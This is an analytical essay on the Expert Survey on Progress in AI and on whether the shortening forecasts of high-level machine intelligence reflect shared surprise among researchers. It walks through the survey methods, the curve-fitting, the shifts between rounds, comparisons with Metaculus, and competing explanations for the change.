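# Do shortening AI researcher forecasts show shared surprise at the pace of progress?

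## The surveys and how their answers become a date

One long series of forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The most quoted question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts uses the answers to calculate the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey. It was 2042 in the 2024 survey, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) after AI Impacts released the results in September 2026.

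Over eight years, the date at which the forecast reaches 50% moved nineteen years earlier. The horizon, meaning the number of years from the survey to that date, fell from 45 to 18.

People disagree about what this shows. VentureBeat, in *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, covered the 2023 round as a story of surprise, with even those inside the field "taken aback" by the speed of progress. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, used the same round to make nearly the opposite point. Its author offered a bet to readers who expect advanced AI much sooner than the median expert does.

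Analysts calculated the year 2042 from many researchers' answers, each consisting of three numbers. The timing questions ask for dates and probabilities, and readers infer surprise by comparing one survey round with the next. Whether that inference holds depends on who answered, what they thought they were dating, and how analysts combined their answers.

### Who received the questionnaire

ESPAI goes to people who have recently published in leading AI venues. For the first two rounds, AI Impacts drew on two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

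| Round | When it ran | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | Authors in 2022 at all six venues | 2,778 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Authors in 2023 at the same six venues | 1,580 |

The 2022 survey went to a random half because the team split its list of email addresses equally with another survey. For 2023 the team collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them. In a small pilot, a $50 reward brought in more answers, so the team offered it to everyone. In 2024, according to Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 for analysis after removing people it had invited by mistake.

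The 2023 invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to click. The questions have hardly changed since 2016. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025) that the team tried questions out on test respondents, who described how they understood the wording as they answered. She also explains that the software keeps the form short by sending each question to a random fraction of respondents, so the number of answers to any one question is well below the totals in the table. In 2023 the HLMI date was based on 1,714 answers.

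The respondents all know AI research, but they have no particular training in forecasting, and in 2023 only 7.6% of them said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the respondents' direct knowledge of technical progress and its obstacles as the strength of such surveys. It also warns that the samples may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace asks readers to treat the answers as "rough estimates".

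### What the respondents were dating

The definition of HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task, on both quality and cost, without human help. Respondents should leave aside any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage, such as being accepted as a member of a jury. The definition also includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." If a hospital could replace its surgeons with cheaper and better machines but chose to keep the surgeons, that choice would not delay HLMI.

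Respondents also have to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional. A researcher who sees a serious chance of a war that halts research for decades must set that chance aside, and she will give an earlier HLMI date than she would without the assumption.

The abbreviation HLMI is older than ESPAI, and its meaning has changed. Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined it as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and also assumed that science would continue undisrupted. Doing most professions at a typical human level is much easier than doing every task at lower cost, as ESPAI's definition requires, so dates from the two surveys do not belong on the same trend line.

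ESPAI also includes a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which sounds similar to HLMI but gets very different answers. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when this is true of every occupation. As with HLMI, the test is feasibility, and respondents are told to ignore the advantages of being human. A random group of respondents (774 in 2023) received this question instead of the one about HLMI.

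Respondents who were asked about FAOL answered other questions first. They estimated when machines could take over four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. They then gave a date for FAOL, without the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Logically, the two events should fall close together, since a machine that can do every task has little left to learn about any job, yet the 2023 answers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI. A newspaper that writes "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is reporting only the answer to the HLMI question.

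### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

ESPAI asks about dates and their uncertainty in two ways. Some respondents are given a probability and asked for the year, while others are given a year and asked for the probability. The software randomly assigns each respondent one version, with equal odds, and uses it throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents state in how many years they think HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they state how likely HLMI is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL and individual occupations, the last period is 50 years instead of 40. Grace and colleagues say this difference entered an earlier survey by mistake and that they kept it so the surveys stay comparable.

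In the 2023 ESPAI, the fixed-years half of respondents put HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities half put it 17 years away. People with a settled view of the future would give matching answers under both framings. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the 2023 results, write that they do not know which framing is more accurate, so they combine the two with equal weight to produce the published date.

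### From three answers to a curve

The analysts clean the data before any fitting. Some people enter a calendar year instead of a number of years, so the analysts convert "2033" into 10. Others give probabilities that fall over time, which is impossible because the chance that something has happened by 2043 cannot be smaller than the chance that it has happened by 2033. In 2023 the team discarded 555 of some 17,800 answers for this reason, from 206 people. The analysts keep "never" as a valid answer. They entered it as 100 million years in the 2023 data and as the longest time given by any other respondent in the 2022 data.

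Each person's three points are awkward to combine with other people's. Adamczewski (2024) explains why in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 round that AI Impacts published. A respondent in the fixed-years half may never have named a year for 50%, while a respondent in the other half has given no probability for 2033. Also, "within ten years" means a different calendar year in every round. To make the answers comparable, the analysts draw a full curve through or near each person's three points, showing the probability that HLMI is feasible by any given time. This curve is called a cumulative distribution function, and it can only rise.

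The analysts take the curve from the gamma family of distributions, which describe waiting times that cannot be negative and may have a long tail. The density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where the shape k controls how slowly the probability builds up at the start and the scale θ, in years, controls how far the distribution stretches over time. The height of the curve at time t, F(t), is the area under that density from zero to t. The analysts fit the curve by finding the k and θ that bring F closest to the respondent's three points.

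Suppose that a respondent in October 2023 answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. These happen to be the median replies that Adamczewski lists for the three HLMI questions in the fixed-probabilities half, so the person is imaginary but ordinary. The computer then looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

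The fitted curve has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.4 years. It reaches 9.5% after 5 years, 50.6% after 20 years and 89.7% after 50 years. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three, so this one misses all three, though by trivial amounts. It crosses 50% in 2043, a little before the twenty-year mark.

A second imaginary respondent, from the fixed-years half, gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. These are again the median replies. The best-fitting gamma curve has a shape of about 1.27 and a scale of about 40.6 years, and gives 13%, 27% and 51% at those times. The fit is visibly looser than before, and the calculation uses 13% for the first decade instead of the 10% this person gave.

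The curve fits some real answers much worse. Adamczewski shows cases in which it passes through two of the points but misses the third. In one, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the data used 99.98% instead. But he finds that most of the fits are acceptable and that better-fitting curves barely change the final date.

### From many curves to one year

The next step is an average, and it matters which way one takes it. The analysts pick a year, read off the height of every respondent's curve in that year, and take the ordinary mean of those probabilities. They do this for every year. If F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₙ are the individual curves, the aggregate forecast at time t is

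(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches one half.

Suppose the two imaginary respondents above were the only ones surveyed. The fixed-probabilities respondent's curve crosses 50% just before year 20, and the fixed-years respondent's crosses it at about year 39. After 26.5 years, the curves are at 64% and 36%, which average to 50%. Counting from October 2023, this makes the aggregate date 2050, which is neither respondent's own 50% date. The midpoint of their own dates would be about three years later. The average curve reaches 50% before that midpoint because the respondent with the earlier date is also more certain about the timing, so her curve rises faster.

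The real calculation for 2023 did the same with 1,714 curves, and the average crossed 50% after 24 years, in 2047.

Averaging the years directly gives too much weight to a few extreme answers. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a handful of people wrote "never" or an enormous number. The analysts average probabilities instead, which limits the effect of each such answer because a probability can't be below zero. These answers still make the group's date later. If one respondent in ten thinks HLMI will never come, the other nine have to reach about 56% on average before the whole group reaches 50%.

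The exact FAOL date also deserves less trust than the exact HLMI date, apart from any doubts about the wording, because it lies well beyond the years covered by the fixed-years questions. Those questions stop at 50 years, and the FAOL crossing came after 93 years. Beyond 50 years, the height of the curves for respondents in the fixed-years half comes from the gamma formula alone. The HLMI crossing, at 24 years, lies between the 20-year and 40-year questions, so for the same half the gamma curve only has to fill a gap between two answers that respondents gave.

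A single year also doesn't show how widely the respondents disagree. In the same fixed-probabilities half, a respondent at the early end (the 15th percentile) expected even odds of HLMI in 7 years, and one at the late end (the 85th) in 50. The narrow 95% confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around their aggregate curve shows how precisely a sample of this size estimates the average, not how closely respondents agree. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. The 19-year shift in the average is large compared with the confidence band but modest compared with the differences between researchers in the same round.

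### How a forecasting platform differs

People also cite dates from public forecasting platforms, of which Metaculus is the best known for questions about AI. Metaculus does not draw a sample, and anyone can register and answer a question. Forecasters can change their forecasts at any time, so the platform's date moves continuously, while ESPAI gives one reading per round. Newcomers to a Metaculus question can see the community's median before they answer, whereas ESPAI respondents open a private link and do not see anyone else's answers from that round. Each Metaculus question also has written resolution criteria, the conditions under which the site will declare that the event has happened and score the forecasts. The question that Grace and colleagues use for comparison asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and anyone can look up the date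 of an announcement. HLMI is defined by what machines could do if somebody built them, and no one has set a test for it. ESPAI paid its respondents the same $50 in 2023 regardless of how accurate their forecasts would turn out to be.

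## How the forecasts moved from 2016 to 2026

Each of the four ESPAI rounds gives a date for the survey's two broad milestones, HLMI and FAOL. AI Impacts edited only a few task descriptions between rounds, so readers can compare the dates directly. Each date in the table is the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

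| Round | HLMI date | HLMI horizon | FAOL date | FAOL horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one or two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, twelve or thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024. More than half of the nineteen-year shift therefore happened between two survey rounds about fourteen months apart.

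The change looks larger when measured in horizons than in dates, because even an unrevised date gets one year closer every year. The HLMI horizon shrank by 27 years between the first round and the last, but eight of those years were elapsed time. Elapsed time made up a larger share of the early change, accounting for six of the eight years by which the horizon shrank between 2016 and 2022.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, which gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all, or almost all, tasks that humans can do by 2060. That date is almost the same as ESPAI's in 2016 and 2022, though the definition is looser because it doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people.

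Sources give two HLMI dates for the 2022 round, 2059 and 2060. Grace and colleagues give 2060 but also describe the same forecast as 37 years away, which implies 2059, the year Portfolio gives. Rounding is the most likely cause. If the aggregate curve crossed 50% about 37.2 years after early July 2022, the middle of the survey period, the crossing would fall in September 2059. Rounding the wait to 37 years gives 2059, while rounding the decimal date, 2059.7, gives 2060. The difference is unimportant, but it explains why some accounts report that the forecast moved by thirteen years in the following round and others report twelve.

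Chance alone in who answered is a poor explanation for the drop between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared answers from the fixed-probabilities half using Yuen's test, which removes the most extreme answers at both ends before comparing two averages, so a few answers of "never" have less effect. The average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The fixed-years half gave much later dates in 2023, as it always does, but its wait of 34 years was still shorter than the 37 years from both halves combined in 2022.

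### Full automation first moved later

FAOL, by contrast, moved more than 25 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 or 2136 to 2164. Grace and colleagues give the first 2016 date in their table and the second in their text. The forecast then moved 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. Over the whole period it moved about forty years earlier, roughly twice as far as HLMI.

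On the FAOL question alone, AI researchers seemed in 2022 to be becoming more cautious, but the early dates are fragile because they rest on few respondents and depend on fitted curves. Only 97 respondents received the question in 2016, and the team had 202 usable answers in 2022, against 774 in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median answers in 2016 were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median date for a 50% chance was therefore about 2116, some twenty years before the aggregate date derived from the fitted curves in the same round.

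The drop between 2022 and 2023 is better supported. In the fixed-probabilities half, the average wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years. The confidence interval runs from 13 to 62 years, so it is fairly clear that the wait fell, but not by how much.

The forecast gap between HLMI and the later milestone, FAOL, has also changed. It was 77 years in 2016, a little over a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024.

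The 2023 questionnaire also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extended each person's answer in a straight line to estimate when the area would reach human level. The median estimate was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. They call the method very rough, since nobody knows how many separate areas must reach human level before machines can do everything. Still, the result gives some reason to treat HLMI as the better guide to what respondents expect.

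### The early end of the curve

A 50% date is the middle of the aggregate forecast. The dates for a 10% chance moved much less, and partly in the other direction.

For HLMI, the 10% date was 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in the 2022 round and 2027 in the 2023 round. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date became fourteen years earlier, while the 10% date became two years later. For FAOL, the 10% date was 2036, then 2050, then 2037, a net change of only one year.

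The aggregate curve took 36 years to climb from 10% to 50% in the 2016 survey, but only 20 years in the 2023 survey. Researchers as a group had always allowed a small chance that HLMI would come very soon, and they mainly changed the probability they gave to the decades after that. The early end also has less room to move, because the 10% date was only about four years away by October 2023 and no answer can place a future event before the day of the survey.

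### How far respondents disagreed

The aggregate forecast moved, but Grace and colleagues find no sign that individuals came to agree. They plotted a random selection of individual forecasts from 2022 and 2023, and both sets spread widely around the aggregate.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2023 the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's, a difference nearly as large as the shift in the whole sample since 2022. Two measures of seniority, time in the field and number of citations, had no significant effect on the HLMI date.

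The respondents seem to know that they disagree. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's. About 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

### Which tasks moved

ESPAI also collects forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent in 2023 saw four of 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. The 2022 survey had about a quarter as many respondents, so its task dates are less precise.

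Grace and colleagues found that, of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. That is much smaller than the HLMI shift, though the tasks were already expected much sooner. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, all but six of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

The forecast for writing fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list moved furthest among the nearer tasks. The expected wait fell by more than half, which put the expected date at about 2030, according to AI Impacts' summary of the round. The next largest drops were for translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document, and then for matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Some of the smallest drops were for beating top players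 at the strategy game StarCraft 2 from video of the screen, assembling LEGO sets from instructions, and folding laundry.

Grace and colleagues also publish the change for each milestone among fixed-probabilities respondents, again after cutting off extreme answers. The table below shows a selection. A positive number means the average wait for a 50% chance was shorter in 2023 than in 2022, and a negative number means it was longer.

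| Milestone | Fall in the average wait (years) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of the job of AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Full automation of the job of surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Beating the fastest humans in a 5 km race with a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
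| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Full automation of the job of truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Assembling LEGO sets | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |
| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

These respondents answer in years from the day of the survey, and the two rounds were about fourteen months apart. A predicted wait therefore had to fall by about 1.2 years for the calendar date to stay the same. The wait for folding laundry fell by 0.7 years, so its predicted date moved about half a year later. For ten of the 32 tasks, the wait did not fall by as much as 1.2 years. That is close to the 11 tasks whose dates moved later when the team combined both halves of the sample.

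Bestselling fiction is the only one of the 32 tasks whose whole confidence interval lies above the same 1.2-year threshold. For the others, the predicted date may not have moved at all. HLMI, FAOL and the job of AI researcher all clear the threshold easily. The well-supported changes are thus mostly in distant and very broad milestones, though the task forecasts generally moved in the same direction.

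Forecasts shortened more for language tasks than for physical tasks or games. Eleven of the 32 tasks mainly involve text or speech: translating, transcribing, reading aloud, answering questions, serving bank customers by telephone, and writing essays or fiction. The average forecast wait for these tasks fell by 2.7 years, which brings their dates forward by about a year and a half. For the three tasks that need a robot body, it fell by 1.3 years, which leaves their dates about where they were. For the seven contests or games, such as Go and poker, it fell by only 0.8 years.

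Forecasts for language tasks moved more than those for physical tasks, but three physical tasks are too few to support a firm contrast. The forecast for the robot race moved more than those for most language tasks, while the one for LEGO assembly moved in the opposite direction. Forecasts for jobs were just as mixed, with a large shift for surgeons and none for truck drivers. Some language forecasts also moved little. For example, the expected wait for a good high-school history essay fell by 1.2 years, no more than the time that had passed.

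**Mathematics and software.** In the fixed-probabilities half, the forecast date for proving original theorems fit for top journals did not get any earlier. In the 2023 round it was still 22 years away, as VentureBeat reported, and solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away. AI Impacts first asked about solving a famous open problem in 2023, along with six other new tasks, so there is no earlier date to compare. Two of those other tasks were building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing one further), and the 2023 respondents expected both to be feasible by 2028.

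Comparing the 2023 forecasts with those from the first round, in 2016, gives nearly the opposite result. Of 18 task forecasts that Grace and colleagues compared, 3 had moved earlier and 15 had moved later. Of the four job forecasts, those for surgeon, retail salesperson and truck driver had also moved later, and only the one for AI researcher had moved earlier.

The questionnaire's design explains part of this. AI Impacts kept every old task, whether or not its own team thought AI had already done it. Suppose researchers in 2016 gave a task an even chance of being done by 2021. A respondent in 2023 can answer only with a number of years from the survey date, so the new date can't be earlier than 2023, even if he thinks the task is nearly done. Forecasts for the tasks that researchers in 2016 expected soonest could therefore hardly have moved any way but later. Distant milestones such as HLMI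 don't face this limit, so the contrast between HLMI and the tasks since 2016 is less puzzling than it seems from the counts alone.

### The rounds and the model releases

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first brought wide attention to language models, came out in 2020, after the first round and about two years before the second opened in 2022. Between those rounds, the HLMI dates differ by a year or two, and the FAOL date moved later.

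The 2022 round closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, nearly seven months before the next round opened in October. Grace and colleagues point to other events between the rounds, including two widely signed public letters about AI safety and the first steps by governments towards regulation. ESPAI collected no forecasts between August 2022 and October 2023, so the series can't show whether the large drop came before or after any one of these events.

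The 2024 round followed another fourteen months later, in December. By then AI had also advanced in mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The HLMI date moved by five years between the two rounds, less than half as far as in the previous interval.

AI Impacts published these answers only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so in early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still cited 2047 as the most recent forecast from a large expert survey. The newest answers in the series were 21 months old when they were published, and they do not show how researchers reacted to the systems of 2025 and 2026.

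### Metaculus and other readings

Metaculus has two much-cited questions about general AI. One is about "weakly general AI". The other is about the "first general AI system" and has a harder test, which includes work with a robot.

Grace and colleagues give the median for the harder question as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The horizon shrank by about ten years, from sixteen to six, and two of those ten years were the passage of time. The early-2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasts on Metaculus's weak and strong questions fell from fifty years away to five, counted from 2025. It adds that the shift extends to the criteria that involve robotics. The fifty-year figure presumably dates from soon after the questions opened, since the median on the harder one was only about sixteen years away in 2023.

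Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner than ESPAI respondents did throughout this period. At the start of 2023, the most recent ESPAI date was about twenty years later than the Metaculus date. By the start of 2025, the gap was eleven years, with ESPAI's date for HLMI at 2042 and the Metaculus date at 2031. The two groups were forecasting different events, but their definitions stayed the same while the gap narrowed, so definitions alone can't explain why it narrowed.

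Other forecasts from around that time fell on both sides of the 2023 ESPAI date of 2047. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2043 from Samotsvety (a group of experienced forecasters), 2040 from Ajeya Cotra in 2022, and 2060 from Holden Karnofsky in 2021. Cotra and Karnofsky both work on AI risk. Forecasts from explicit models differed far more. One that uses the human brain to estimate the computing power needed gave 2052, while one that counts the new insights still required gave a year beyond 3000. Some of these forecasts are for AI that transforms the economy rather than AI that matches people at everything.

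In the most recent poll, from October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to research papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them think artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% expect it in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expects AGI in three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. Yet 52.4% also said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.

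The poll can't be treated as a fifth ESPAI data point. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition leaves out physical work and cost, and it requires only a wide range of tasks, while ESPAI's covers all of them. The sample is also less than a tenth the size of ESPAI's in 2024, and Cybernews did not limit it to authors at leading venues.

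## The competing explanations of the shift

At least four explanations fit the nineteen-year shift in the HLMI date. Researchers may have recognised that AI was progressing faster than they had expected. The dates may be so sensitive to wording and calculation that a modest change in researchers' views moved them by many years. Different people may have answered. Researchers may also have been swayed by publicity and by one another. All four could be partly true, so the question is how much of the shift each explains.

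### Three claims in "shared surprise"

Surprise, as in VentureBeat's account of the 2023 round, is only one possible reason why the answers changed. To say that the forecasts show shared surprise is to make three claims:

- Forecasts changed.
- They changed because progress beat expectations.
- People who otherwise disagree all changed.

Two survey rounds with the same question are enough to check whether forecasts changed. The 2022 aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% in 2047, the year in which the 2023 forecast reached 50%. The group's probability of HLMI by 2047 therefore rose by roughly 17 percentage points. The true rise was probably a little smaller, because curves of this kind flatten as they climb and so tend to run above the straight line.

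Shorter forecasts alone do not show that progress beat expectations. A researcher who expected a system as good as GPT-4 in 2023 had no reason to change her forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when one appeared. She might also change the date without being surprised by any AI system, for example after hearing an argument she had not considered.

The third claim is about individuals, but the published ESPAI dates describe groups. The average probability could rise by 17 points because everyone's rose by 17 points, or because one respondent in five went from 10% to 95% and the other four did not move. In the second case, the field as a whole would not have been surprised.

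Whether forecasters who disagree have all shortened their timelines matters because they are less likely to share the same mistaken assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If someone who expected HLMI in 2035 and someone who expected it in 2150 both move to earlier dates, the same thing has probably influenced them both, but it could be either a striking AI result or a headline.

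### Recognition: AI did things sooner than expected

If a researcher expects that machines will take ten years to manage a task, and one does it after three, she has probably underestimated the speed of the whole field. She should then also bring forward her dates for things that machines still can't do.

Researchers made this argument before ChatGPT. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) argued that recent advances in deep learning might lead experts to predict HLMI sooner than they had in 2012 and 2013. Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. The team suggests that improved language models may explain the earlier date.

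In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents directly whether their area of AI had seen more progress in the second half of their time working in it than in the first, and most said that it had. The median respondent had spent five years in the area, so a typical person was comparing the period since about early 2021 with the two or three years before it. These answers are good evidence that researchers thought progress had sped up, but weaker evidence that they were surprised, since some may have expected it to speed up.

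Another argument for recognition is that different kinds of forecast moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power. It calls these methods independent and concludes that their agreement "strengthens the signal", but adds that all of them have serious limitations.

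Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes the boldest version of the case. He compared eighteen months of progress with forecasts from AI experts, the public, himself and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on earlier questions. He concludes that nearly all of them expected slower progress than occurred, and that only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

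Todd's account of his own errors shows how a well-informed person can underestimate the pace of progress. In early 2025, he did not know whether the previous year's faster pace would last or fall back to the older trend. He often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued.

However, Todd's eighteen months began after the latest ESPAI round closed in December 2024, so the progress he describes can't have caused researchers to shorten their forecasts in 2023. It can count against the view that they overreacted. To support recognition as the cause, one needs earlier forecasts that had already proved too slow when the shift happened.

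### Measurement: a small change in belief, a large change in date

Few people have a settled probability that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. If respondents make up a number when surveyed, small details of the survey may change it a great deal. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave far lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

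The calculation also adds uncertainty. Adamczewski shows that, with the original method, the 2023 answers give a 50% date of 2047 for the HLMI question and 2110 for the FAOL question. He gets 2073 by pooling the two questions with equal weight and taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean. He allows that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable".

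Even small technical choices change the forecast dates. The 2022 HLMI date appears as both 2059 and 2060. Grace and colleagues explain that they made small changes to their code and cleaned the data better between surveys, which moved the date slightly, so the difference is not due to rounding. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers, combining the curves differently, and got 2058, three years earlier than the published date.

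The shape of the curves strengthens the case, particularly for FAOL. In the 2022 forecast, the probability of FAOL rose from 10% in 2050 to 50% in 2164. A straight line between those points passes through about 33% in 2116, the year in which the 2023 forecast reached 50%. The probability of FAOL by 2116 therefore rose by roughly 17 points between the two forecasts, about the same as for HLMI by 2047. Yet the 50% date moved 48 years for FAOL and 13 for HLMI, because the same change in probability moves the date further when the curve is flatter.

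This makes the 48-year figure much less impressive, but a rise from a third to a half is still a real change of opinion. Unstable answers also don't explain why the forecasts moved earlier. If respondents are guessing, their answers should vary in both directions, and much of that variation should cancel out in a sample of hundreds.

A bias that stays the same from round to round should cancel out too. If the wording makes everyone's date ten years too early in every round, the difference between rounds will be unaffected. So it matters that ESPAI has kept its questions almost identical. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 survey's data is not directly comparable with its own, because the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

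Adamczewski examined a single round and did not argue that measurement produced the shift. That argument would require showing that the same questions affected people differently in 2023 than in 2022, or that the shift largely disappears under another reasonable calculation.

### Composition: different people answered

A group's average forecast can change when its members change, even if nobody changes their mind. This is called a composition effect, and an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom shows how it could arise. The people most interested in the subject, delegates at a conference on artificial general intelligence, were also the most willing to answer. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports that 64% of them replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited. They also typically expected HLMI earlier than the other respondents.

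ESPAI's sample has changed in several ways. The four venues added in 2023 brought in researchers from a wider range of specialties. The field has also grown quickly, and at least half of the 2023 respondents had spent no more than five years in their area, so many of them were probably not working in it in 2016. The response rate has also fallen. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a rate of 21% for 2016. It was 15% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio.hu, 10% in 2024.

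Grace and colleagues raise the change of venues as a limitation of their comparison, though they describe the people surveyed in 2022 and 2023 as "a similar participant pool". They also report that, where they checked, the 2023 respondents from the two original venues held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

Readers have also worried that people who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, one reader proposed raising the response rate by inviting a smaller random sample of about 4,000 people and paying each of them $100. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking for a numerical estimate of the bias.

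A rough formula helps to answer Christiano's question for any particular group:

change in the average date ≈ change in the group's share of the sample × difference between its date and everyone else's

In 2023, there was an 11-year gap between the forecasts of respondents with a first degree from Asia and those of everyone else. If that group's share of the sample had risen from 30% to 50%, to use an invented example, the average forecast would have moved by about 2.2 years. Even a rise from 0% to 100% would have moved it by only about 11 years. Changes in who responded could therefore explain the whole shift only if some groups' forecasts differed much more than this, or if several groups' shares changed at once.

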